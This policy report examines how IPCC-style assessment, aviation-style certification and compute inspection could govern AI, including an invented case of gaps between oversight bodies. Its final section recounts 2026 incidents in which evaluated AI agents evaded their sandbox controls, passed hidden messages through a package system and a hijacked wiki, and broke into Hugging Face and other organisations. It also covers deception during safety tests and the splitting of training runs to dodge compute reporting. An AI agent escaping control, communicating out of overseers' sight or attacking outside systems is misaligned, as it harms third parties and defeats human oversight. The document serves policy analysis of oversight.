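In September 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, on an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at one company broke into another's systems. An IPCC-style process could not have responded so soon after the incident. The panel found that stopping the agents did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones. It also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, an awkward conclusion for the panel because its mandate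 excludes military AI.

### Does assessment change policy if nobody has to respond?

An IPCC report sometimes leads a government to change its policy. A week after the IPCC published its report on 1.5°C of warming, the British government asked its official climate advisers whether the country should change its target for 2050, though no international body had required it to reconsider. They recommended cutting net greenhouse gas emissions to zero, and Parliament put that target into law in June 2019.

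Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, however, provided a domestic procedure. It had set up the advisory committee and allowed ministers to change the target if scientific knowledge developed significantly. The committee therefore had the job of turning the IPCC's findings into advice, and the government already had a target to revise. A country without such a procedure could have received the same report without acting on it.

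Governments' efforts to delay reports also suggest that assessments matter. Three delegates told Climate Home News that China and some other high-income developing countries wanted to keep the next IPCC reports out of the stocktake because they feared pressure to cut emissions. The delegates were anonymous and were describing other people's motives, and China's public statements supported cooperation between the IPCC and the climate talks. But governments argued over the publication date at six meetings, which they would have had little reason to do if they expected everyone to ignore the reports.

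However, annual global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60% higher than in 1990, when the IPCC published its first assessment. They might have grown more without the IPCC, though nobody can measure that difference directly. Still, more than three decades of increasingly confident findings have not been enough to bring emissions down.

The record for AI is short and not very encouraging. The first International AI Safety Report went to the Paris summit of February 2025, but the summit produced no binding rules, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its final declaration. At the launch of the UN panel's preliminary report in July 2026, António Guterres told governments "Do not wait" (United Nations, 2026). Governments discussed the findings at the Global Dialogue in Geneva the following week. They will meet again in New York in May 2027, when the panel's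 next annual report is due (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Preliminary Report* page).

The Dialogue could ask more of governments without becoming a regulator. For instance, it could require each government to reply in writing within six months, saying what it had done about a finding or why it had done nothing. Governments might accept this more readily than rules that let a panel's findings trigger inspections or block a certificate. They would not have to change policy, but their officials would have a deadline and critics could quote the replies.

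### Speed and independence, or government approval?

Speed matters more for AI than for climate. The UN panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act, but may be too late by the time it arrives. A summary that took years to approve would often describe models no longer in use. Independence matters as well, because governments are rivals in AI and sometimes its customers. A government that wanted its own companies to stay ahead could use line-by-line approval to remove a finding about their models.

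There is also a serious case for government approval, because a country that has helped to choose the questions and agree on the text is more likely to use the result in negotiations. Tony Oweke, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article, previously negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. He recalls that the bloc wanted governments to have some administrative link to the UN panel and more say in nominating its members, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. For a country with few AI researchers and no frontier company, a seat in an approval session may be its best chance to affect the assessment. The General Assembly's resolution left the panel's working procedures vague because governments could not agree on them, so they may argue about government influence again.

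A wide membership can create pressure for a faster process as well as a slower one. India and others argue that developing countries need more time, but the small island state of Vanuatu reportedly said that delaying the IPCC's reports would deprive countries of scientific information before important meetings (Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history*). A country with few scientists may find it harder to review a draft quickly but also need the finished report more.

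A text can still be political when it is written independently of governments. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticises the panel's definition of AI because it leaves out the people who design and train the systems. This could make it easier for policymakers to overlook a company's responsibility. Line-by-line approval by governments might have caught the omission, but it might equally have caused it, since governments can easily agree on a definition that assigns no responsibility. A public review round like the one the IPCC runs for its drafts would be a simpler remedy, and could be limited to the annual report so that urgent briefs still came out quickly.

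Not every document has to involve both sides of this trade-off. Governments could choose the main questions for the annual report, leave the answers to the experts, and promise in advance to meet and respond. This would be closer to the Montreal Protocol than to the IPCC. It would protect the text from governments that dislike it, but those governments would then have less reason to feel bound by it. The ozone panels can work this way only because a treaty already binds the countries that receive their reports.

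## What does aviation-style certification need in order to work on AI?

Aviation certification works because an authority can ground an unapproved aircraft, and because engineers largely agree on what counts as a dangerous failure and how to estimate its probability. The European Commission can now keep an AI model off the EU market, but nobody has an agreed way to estimate how likely a frontier model is to cause a disaster.

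### Who certifies what

National and regional authorities certify aircraft designs and approve any major changes to them. They also approve the factories that build the aircraft and the airlines that fly them. ICAO audits each country's laws, resources and procedures for overseeing aviation, and emphasises that these audits do not cover airlines, airports or other companies.

FAA's *How it Works* (2026) sets type certification within a process of seven phases, which also covers production:

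1. The manufacturer describes the aircraft and applies for a certificate. The FAA assigns a project manager and begins to assess the risks.
2. The FAA fixes the "certification basis", the set of rules that this design must meet. It can write special conditions for unusual features.
3. The manufacturer drafts plans that name the tests, analyses, inspections or simulations it will use to show compliance. The FAA decides whether these methods are sound.
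4. The FAA audits the factory and its quality controls.
5. The manufacturer tests the aircraft on the ground and in the air. The FAA inspects prototypes and oversees the flight tests.
6. The FAA confirms that the design meets every requirement and issues the type certificate.
7. The FAA issues a production certificate once the manufacturer shows that it can consistently build aircraft to the approved design.

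An aircraft manufacturer and the FAA settle the rules and the kinds of evidence before the decisive tests, so the manufacturer can't choose its tests after seeing the results. AI developers often can, because they largely design their own safety evaluations.

A type certificate covers one design, so the FAA also needs rules for modified aircraft. The FAA's *Order 8110.4C* (2005) has a separate chapter on changes, which distinguishes major from minor ones and addresses which requirements a changed product must meet.

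### How exclusion gives the rules force

ICAO relies on its members to enforce its standards. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues explain that the FAA assesses whether other countries' oversight meets those standards, and can bar a country's airlines from the United States if its oversight falls short. China recognises foreign airworthiness certificates and crew licences only if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum.

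The sanction can be partial. When the FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing US flights but could not add new ones until the FAA restored the country's rating in September 2023. Airlines have few ways around such a sanction, because they have to land in a market to serve it and the largest markets apply similar rules.

ICAO began auditing all its members in January 1999 in response to widespread concern about safety oversight, according to ICAO's *USOAP Background and Evolution*. Recent audits have used a list of 790 questions, and a country's score is the share of applicable questions on which auditors find its arrangements satisfactory. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* gives an average score of 68.67% at the end of 2024, up from 62.47% ten years earlier.

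Governments do better at writing rules than at applying them. In ICAO's audits, they averaged 78% on basic aviation law, but 63% on surveillance and 57% on resolving safety problems. Among repeat audits, 50 scores rose and 39 fell. Fatal accidents have fallen since the audits began, but ICAO also credits better technology and other safety measures, so the figures do not show how much the audits contributed.

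### What certification depends on

Aviation authorities can measure failure. Under US rules, any failure that would prevent an airliner from flying on and landing safely must be "extremely improbable", which FAA guidance puts at about one in a billion per flight hour. A manufacturer couldn't show this with test flights alone, because 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without such a failure, or roughly 340,000 years of flying with one aircraft.

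Engineers calculate the probability from the failure rates of the parts instead. Suppose a sensor gives a false reading once in 100,000 hours, and a system becomes dangerous only if two independent sensors fail in the same hour. The probability is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, a tenth of the limit.

AI developers can't yet do the same for a frontier model, because a neural network has no components with known failure rates. Using one copy of a model to check another also helps less than adding a second sensor to an aircraft, since both copies are likely to make the same mistake. Regulators would also first have to agree which outcomes count as failures. A crash is easy to recognise, but people disagree about how much help a model can give a chemist before it becomes dangerous.

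Certification also depends on a stable design. An airline may fly the same type of aircraft for decades, and the manufacturer must get approval for major changes. AI developers replace or update their models within months. Customers can also retrain a model or give it new tools, which may let it do things that no evaluator tested. The authority would soon have a long queue if it had to issue a new certificate for every update, but if it never issued new ones, the original would soon describe a different product.

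When an aircraft crashes, an independent body has to find out why. In the United States this is the job of the National Transportation Safety Board, which is separate from the FAA and can criticise it. But ICAO found that only 44% of states had an independent accident investigation authority, and accident investigation was the lowest-scoring of its eight audit areas. AI has no established independent body to investigate its accidents.

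Finally, the authority needs enough people who understand the product. According to ICAO, aviation or accident investigation authorities in 45% of states can't reliably recruit and keep enough qualified staff, partly because industry pays more. AI regulators will probably find this even harder. Trager and colleagues observe that a few private organisations hold most of the expertise for writing AI standards, and a regulator would have to oversee those same organisations.

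### What went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX

On 8 March 2017 the FAA certified the first version of the Boeing 737 MAX by amending an existing type certificate, because the aircraft was the 12th derivative of a design it had first certified in 1967. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) describes MCAS, new software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wings meet the air.

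On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit told the crew which switches would cut power to the controls MCAS was moving, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention that the crew had used the switches. The next day, a different crew took off in the same aircraft without this information. It crashed after 13 minutes, killing all 189 people on board.

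On 10 March 2019 another faulty reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after takeoff and killed 157 people. China grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March and the European Union on 12 March. The FAA, which had certified the plane, grounded it on 13 March. The worldwide grounding lasted 20 months, according to NBC Bay Area.

Boeing's own employees had done part of the certification work under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization, which lets a manufacturer's staff carry out some checks on the FAA's behalf. In 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the arrangement at Boeing did not ensure that these employees were independent enough. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The inspector general also criticised the limited resources of the FAA's Boeing oversight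 office, which had just 47 employees, as World of Aviation reported.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure was harsher, blaming "grossly insufficient oversight" and an FAA too close to the company it regulated. The Democratic majority's staff wrote its report, but concern about Boeing's influence was bipartisan. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, which then had a Republican chairman, found that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure. The FAA ran those tests after the crashes, while it was deciding whether the aircraft could fly again.

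The inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, which is troubling for anyone who wants to copy it. The inspector general also found that FAA guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in an existing model of aircraft. A developer that adds new abilities to an approved AI model could benefit from a similar gap, perhaps without meaning to.

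Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. It also gives the FAA a say in which of the manufacturers' employees do delegated work, and penalises managers who interfere with them. Congress did not end delegation. Doing so would have required the FAA to hire many more engineers. The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations, but two are still open. One is to update the rule on changed products to address new technology.

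In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 in flight, and investigators found that four bolts had been missing. The design was sound, but the factory had not built the aircraft to match the design. AI has a similar problem when a company tests a model and then releases it with different safeguards or tools. An authority that approved only the tested version would miss these changes.

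An AI authority would probably have to delegate more than the FAA does, at least at first, because the developers have most of the experts, the computing power and the access to unreleased models. The 737 MAX case suggests that the authority should hire enough specialists to question the developers' assumptions before it relies on the developers' employees, and that it should protect those employees from their managers.

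### Certifying countries instead of models

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries. To qualify, a country would need laws that meet international standards and a regulator able to enforce them. In their sketch, national regulators would license the development and release of models trained with more than a set number of operations (for example, 10²⁴). They would also license companies that train models above a certain amount of compute, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

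The two example figures are compatible. At 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, 1,000 H100 chips would need 29 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, so the smallest licensed data centre could train the smallest licensed model in about a month. With B200 chips and 8-bit arithmetic, it would take less than a week.

As in Ho and colleagues' design, members could refuse imports from uncertified countries, including any product whose supply chain includes AI from them. They could also refuse to export advanced chips to those countries. In a stronger version, a country would have to adopt these restrictions to be certified. Governments are often reluctant to punish a country that breaks an agreement, because each would rather leave the burden to others, but under this version a government that failed to apply the restrictions would risk its own certificate. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that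 the stronger version would be harder to launch and could collapse if a few large markets left.

The proposal takes its division of labour from ICAO. An international body, the IAIO, would audit governments, while national authorities would regulate companies and decide whom to exclude. This would keep international inspectors away from leading developers' secrets. A small country without the necessary experts could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, but would still have to punish violations itself.

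The IAIO would judge countries by a method taken from the Financial Action Task Force. The Task Force examines whether a country has rules against money laundering and whether those rules achieve 11 specified outcomes. It puts countries with weak measures on a "grey" or "black" list. Results matter because a country can have a good aviation law and still fail to fix known safety problems, as ICAO's audit scores show.

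Lists and trade restrictions work best against countries that others can afford to exclude. When Trager and colleagues published their proposal, the Task Force's black list contained Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. Excluding the United States or China from the AI trade would cost the other members far more. Trager and colleagues note that the permanent members of the Security Council have more similar interests in aviation and nuclear power than in AI.

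Trade restrictions would also be harder to apply to AI than to aircraft. Airport staff can identify an arriving aircraft and its airline, but a customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car. Trager and colleagues describe how auditors trace certified timber through the companies that trade it, and mention techniques for marking digital files. A mark might survive on an image or a copy of a model, but it would be little help in tracing an idea or a few lines of code.

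The scheme would cover only civilian AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act also excludes systems for exclusively military, defence or national-security purposes. In aviation, the Chicago Convention does not apply to military aircraft. The line between civilian and military is harder to draw for AI, because an army and an insurance company can use the same model, whereas a fighter jet is easy to tell from an airliner.

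### AI oversight in late 2026

In September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The vice president presented the administration's approach as working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). However, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving the agreement legal force.

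The Accord originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by the end of the month. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

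The auditors may therefore start a month before the companies have standards for them to check. In type certification, the FAA settles the rules first. The companies also choose and presumably pay their own auditors, which creates a conflict of interest like the one at Boeing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, which is a fair question even though Desai's firm sells AI audits and could gain from stricter requirements. In forestry, an accreditation body checks the firms that certify timber, as Trager and colleagues describe, but the December commitments do not include such a body.

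The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

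The table compares the main elements of certification. The EU column covers general-purpose models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

| Element | Civil aviation | White House Accord | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards | ICAO minimum and national rules | Companies' internal standards, due January 2027 | Legal duties, with a voluntary code of practice for the details |
| Outside examination | National authority, with some work delegated to the manufacturer | Auditor hired by the company | Commission can evaluate a model |
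| Approval before use | Required | None | None |
| Changes to the product | Major changes need approval | Not in the December commitments | Duties continue after release, but changes need no approval |
| Power to exclude | Authority can ground aircraft or bar airlines | None | Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| Accident investigation | Independent body in some states | Not in the December commitments | Developer must report serious incidents; no separate investigator |
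| Audit of the regulator | ICAO | None | No international audit |

The EU can bar AI models from its market, and this kind of exclusion is what gives aviation rules their force. But an aircraft cannot fly until an authority approves it, whereas an AI model can go on sale unless the Commission intervenes. The Commission therefore has to notice a problem and build a case while people are already using the model. Its inquiry into AI agents that escaped from tests may show what the Commission can do before a model is released.

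Withdrawal is also less effective for models that have been released for download. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers. The Commission can stop a company from distributing a downloadable model, but it cannot recall the copies people already have. For these models, only approval before release would work like grounding an aircraft.

### Can a regulator certify what nobody can fully test?

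Critics of AI certification can argue that no agreed test shows a frontier model to be safe. A model may recognise a test, and evaluators may not think to look for an ability it has. A certificate might then increase people's trust in a dangerous model.

One reply is that regulators can certify how a developer works instead of certifying that its model is safe. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett (2021), in *AI Certification*, found that existing programmes and proposals neglected to certify management processes. Because the technology changes quickly, they advised building certification around governance criteria that stay useful, such as ethics training for developers, and adjusting the technical criteria over time. A regulator could likewise check who is able to copy a model, whether safety staff can delay a release, and whether the company keeps unfavourable test results. It could do this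 without proof that the model is safe, just as ICAO audits governments without testing aircraft.

Such checks are possible, as the reply says, and probably worth having. But ICAO's audits of governments are useful because national authorities examine the aircraft against measurable requirements. If an IAIO certified a national regulator, and that regulator certified a developer's procedures, someone inside the company would still have to decide whether the evidence about a particular model was good enough. Even the 737 MAX had passed through an established process in a country with a long record of safe aviation. Trager and colleagues partly accept this point, since their scheme depends on countries first agreeing on minimum standards.

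The objection also sets a higher standard than aviation meets. No single test shows that an aircraft is safe, and a test can be useful even if it catches only some of the dangerous products. Suppose 10 out of 100 models are dangerous, and a test identifies eight of them without rejecting any safe ones. The authority would certify 92 models, and two of those would be dangerous, which reduces the share of dangerous models from 10% to about 2%. That is a large improvement, provided the certificate states which dangers the authority tested for and does not call the model "safe".

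Some standards are easier to agree on than others. Trager and colleagues think that, without learning many of the developers' secrets, regulators could set standards for testing whether a model gives instructions for terrorism. Setting a good compute threshold may require knowing how efficient the latest algorithms are. Standards for testing whether a model would deceive its developers are even harder to agree on, because a deceptive model could also behave deceptively during the test.

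Aviation authorities have also improved their requirements by learning from accidents. An AI regulator could start doing this before anyone agrees on a complete test. Investigators would need access to a company's records and the right to publish their findings. Companies would have to report near misses as well as disasters. The crew that survived the flight to Jakarta had learned how to stop MCAS, but the pilots who took off the next day did not know how to stop it.

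## What happens where the three parts meet?

A compute inspectorate, a certification office and a scientific panel can each follow their own rules and still let a dangerous model reach users. The invented case below shows how this could happen. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and hacked other organisations. Those incidents exposed several of the same gaps, and one that the case does not cover.

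### One model, three bodies

Suppose governments have adopted a combined design with three parts:

- An inspectorate modelled on the IAEA. Data centres in its member countries must report any training job of more than 10²⁵ operations, and inspectors keep what they learn confidential.
- National certification offices modelled on aviation authorities. A developer needs a certificate before it can sell a model, and each member country accepts the others' certificates.
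- A scientific panel modelled on the IPCC, but faster. It publishes a report every May, using evidence available by the end of February.

A company called Arden trains a model called Kestrel between January and April. The run takes 5.4×10²⁵ operations. No single data centre has enough spare chips, so Arden divides the work equally among six. Each performs 9×10²⁴ operations, which would take about 2,600 H100 chips 100 days. Four of the data centres are in Arden's home country, which belongs to all three bodies. The other two are in a country that has not joined the inspectorate.

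In June the home country's certification office tests and approves Kestrel. In August a foreign customer called Brill, whose government belongs only to the panel, retrains a copy of Kestrel with another 3×10²⁴ operations to make it better at finding flaws in software. Brill starts selling the result worldwide in September. In October university researchers discover that Brill's version can break into the control systems of water utilities.

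| Step | Inspectorate | Certification offices | Scientific panel | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, January to April | Sees the right number of chips at four sites and no reportable job; may not share customers' records | See nothing yet | Sees nothing | Nobody |
| Certification, June | Gets no copy of the application | Home office sees Arden's records and test results; may publish only the certificate | Sees the certificate; its May report came too early to cover Kestrel | Home office must approve or refuse |
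| Retraining, August | Sees nothing, because the job is small and outside its territory | See nothing unless Arden or Brill tells them | Sees nothing | Nobody |
| Worldwide sale, September | Has no role | See a product with a certified model inside; may share complaints | Sees Brill's advertising | Nobody, unless an office decides that this is a new model |
| Discovery, October | Could help to trace the training; may not publish what it finds | Can reopen the certificate and warn other offices | Can publish a warning; next full report is in May | Nobody |

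Nobody in this story has lied or broken a rule.

### How the warning gets lost

Officials from the three bodies would have trouble matching their records even if they wanted to, because each body examines something different. Inspectors look for training jobs at a site, certification offices approve a version of a model, and the panel assesses AI in general. A data centre's log might contain a customer's name and a job number, but nothing to connect it with five other logs or with a certificate for Kestrel.

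A company could also split a training run on purpose. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to "structuring", in which criminals divide a large sum of money into deposits too small for a bank to report. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a run on 100,000 H100s spread over 20 data centres of 5,000 each. If that cost 30% more than using one site, a government determined to cheat could easily afford it. But the 30% is an assumption, and it is unclear how well training across distant sites can keep up with the frontier.

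The EU avoids this problem by counting all the computation used to train a model, wherever it takes place. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ operations or learning that it will. Arden would have had to report Kestrel under that rule. But the Commission would be relying on Arden's own arithmetic, which is what an inspectorate is meant to avoid.

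The proposed treaties in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) set different thresholds. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁵ operations and Scher would ban those above 10²⁴, so Kestrel would be illegal under both. Miotti and Aguirre would ban only runs above 10²⁷ and would license or monitor those above 10²⁵. They would also regulate processing speed, Miotti from 10¹⁷ operations a second and Aguirre from 10¹⁸. Each of Arden's six sites would exceed both figures, because it has 2,600 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A rule on speed would have alerted inspectors to the four sites they could visit, which a rule on each site's total operations missed.

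Miotti would also ban speeds above 10¹⁹. The six sites together could reach about 1.6×10¹⁹, so Kestrel's legality would depend on whether six connected data centres count as one.

Brill's retraining raises a similar question about when a changed model becomes a new one. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Kestrel that would be 1.8×10²⁵ operations, and Brill used a sixth of that. A company could spend 1.7×10²⁵ operations retraining Kestrel and stay below the threshold, although a new model trained with that much compute would be presumed to pose a systemic risk. The rule spares thousands of small firms from pointless paperwork, but the amount of retraining is a poor measure of how dangerous the resulting model is.

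The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement requires the agency to protect commercial secrets, and the IPCC excludes unpublished material that its reviewers cannot see. If an AI regime copied both rules, its panel would be unable to use the inspectors' best evidence. The inspectorate could publish totals for the whole industry, but if only a handful of companies train models as large as Kestrel, rivals might be able to infer an individual company's figures from those totals.

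Laws can also keep authorities from sharing information with each other. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that some US state laws restrict what a state may pass on from companies' assessments of their internal AI use. A federal agency might need that information. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with other countries, provided they first agree on how to protect it.

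The panel's timetable causes a further delay. If the panel reports annually and stops accepting evidence three months before publication, the first report that could cover a new model would come out three to 15 months after the model's release. If models are released on random dates and replaced every six months, only a quarter would still be current when that report came out. The panel could issue urgent briefs between reports, but somebody would have to bring it the evidence.

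Membership also leaves gaps. Inspectors have no right to enter two of the six data centres, and no certification office has authority over Brill. The home office could withdraw Kestrel's certificate, but that would hurt Arden and its other customers and would not delete Brill's copy. Other member countries could bar Brill's product from their markets once they had decided that Kestrel's certificate did not cover it.

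By October the researchers have published their finding and the danger is public knowledge. The panel has no power to order anything, the inspectors have found no violation, and the home office approved a different version. Officials at each body can reasonably expect another body to act first.

### When one part fills another's gap

The outcome would be better if a small rule change made the certification office ask every applicant for a model's total training compute and compare the answer with the inspectorate's list. Kestrel's 5.4×10²⁵ operations would be well above the threshold, but no data centre would have reported a job for it. The office could alert the inspectors, who would go to the four sites and ask for the logs. Inspectors cannot go to the other two sites, which are in a country that never joined the inspectorate, but Arden needs a certificate, so the office could refuse to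 certify Kestrel until Arden supplied those logs too.

Inspectors can help the certification office in turn. If they found a large training run and no application for a certificate followed, the office would know that a powerful model existed and that its developer might be using it privately.

European law already contains one link of this kind. The Commission can class a model as a systemic risk even if its training compute was below the threshold, and the AI Act's scientific panel can prompt this with a formal alert. The experts can therefore help correct cases where the threshold wrongly excludes a model, but the Commission decides whether to act on their alert.

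These examples work only if an official has both a reason to compare records and permission to share the result. Otherwise, the office would file Kestrel's compute figure and the inspectors would never see it.

### A simple reliability model

As an illustration with invented probabilities, suppose the three parts of a combined design work in a given case with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and that they fail independently.

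If the design needs all three, it works with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504, or about 50%. If any one is enough, it fails only when all three fail, so it works with probability 1 − (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.994, or about 99%.

If there is also a 20% chance that a shared cause disables all three parts at once, both results shrink by a fifth. Rivalry between great powers could be such a cause if governments expelled inspectors, rejected each other's certificates and withdrew their experts from the panel.

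| Arrangement | Independent failures | With a 20% chance of a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| All three parts needed | 50% | 40% |
| Any one part enough | 99% | 80% |
| Any part can warn, but only the 0.7 part can act | 70% | 56% |

An inspector, a certification office, a panel or a university laboratory can each detect a danger on its own and warn others, so overlapping bodies are useful even if none is very reliable. Enforcement, however, generally needs every part to work. To force a dangerous model off the market, someone has to find it, someone has to establish that it breaks a rule, and an authority has to exclude it. UN sanctions for nuclear violations depend on a similar series of steps.

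Most combined designs would do both, so the table's last row may be the most realistic. Extra bodies can make a warning almost certain, but if only one of them can act, the design is no more reliable than that body.

The shared cause does much more damage to the arrangement with spare parts, raising its chance of failure from 0.6% to about 20%. Adding a fourth body exposed to the same cause would barely reduce that, but halving the chance of the shared cause would raise the success rate from 80% to about 89%. The arrangement that needs all three parts would gain more from repairing the weakest one. Raising that part from 0.7 to 0.9 would increase the arrangement's success rate from 40% to 52%, whereas halving the chance of the shared cause would increase it only to 45%.

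Rivalry is one possible shared cause of failure, and reliance on the same source is another. In the invented case, Arden supplies the training records, runs many of the tests and publishes much of the research that the panel reads. If Arden made an honest mistake about what Kestrel could do, all three bodies might repeat it.

### The agents that escaped in 2026

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out long tasks by itself. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in a test of hacking ability got around the controls meant to keep them offline. Agents working on separate tasks left messages for each other in a system for distributing software packages. Then they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for solutions to the test.

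Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), by contrast, describes incidents in which its models had internet access by mistake, although it was stated in their instructions that they had none. The models attacked three real organisations, in most cases believing these were part of the exercise. Anthropic found the incidents by searching 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure.

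The table combines the companies' own dates with press reports.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| April | Earliest of Anthropic's incidents | Apparently nobody |
| Late May | OpenAI's agents reach the internet from a test | One team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but the evaluation continues | On-call staff at OpenAI |
| 10–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects and stops the attack |
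| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public, but not who was responsible |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI investigates a new alert, links its agents to the attack and says so | Hugging Face, then the public |
| 23–30 July | Anthropic finds its three incidents, contacts the organisations and publishes an account | Its test contractor and two of the three organisations, then the public |
| 2 August | The European Commission's enforcement powers begin | |
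| October | The Commission sends both companies formal requests for information | The Commission had judged their voluntary documents insufficient |
| Early December | The Commission is still assessing the replies | |

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports the June alert. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, describes the Commission's requests, citing Euronews. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December but might do so that month or in January.

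### Which body had authority?

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the state's law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, although the law seems meant for such incidents. Since January 2026, it has required the largest developers to tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it.

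Arnold and Llerena are more cautious. They explain that California, New York and Illinois share one definition of a critical safety incident, with four categories. Three require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents may have met some of these conditions, but probably not all. Arnold and Llerena object that officials often need a report to find out whether the conditions apply.

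A broader definition could have made a large difference. If OpenAI had been required to report any escape to the internet, a 15-day deadline counted from 26 May would have fallen on 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

In the EU, the dispute is about when the AI Act starts to apply. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The duty to report serious incidents applies to models already on the market, and OpenAI says the model mainly responsible for the attack was never released. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the attack probably falls outside the reporting rules, and notes that aviation's independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as certified operations.

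The Commission has not accepted this reading. It told MLex (2026) that it would judge each incident separately and that a company's internal use of a model might count as putting it on the market. Its guidelines already say this about models used in internal processes that are essential to a service for others. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argued that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said that judging case by case did not give companies enough legal certainty.

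Before the incidents, Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, had called the Act's coverage of internally used models an open question. Pistillo reads the Act as covering most internal use, but arguably not testing before that use begins. OpenAI's evaluation looks more like such testing. Uuk's argument fits the purpose of the law better, since Hugging Face suffered the same intrusion whether or not the model was for sale. However, the legislators who excluded real-world testing from the exemption probably had planned trials in mind, so a court might not apply the exclusion to an accident.

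The answer could differ between the two companies. Anthropic's incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. If Anthropic was already selling either of the named models in the EU when it ran the tests, it would be harder to describe those tests as pre-release testing.

OpenAI did report a related incident to the Commission. Its agents had taken over a disused German-language wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts there, mostly to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers uncovered the incident. OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September and filed a report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission would not say when it received the report, though the Act requires developers to report without undue delay. The wiki incident caused no measurable harm and was much less serious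 than the attack on Hugging Face, but whether that attack had to be reported is still disputed.

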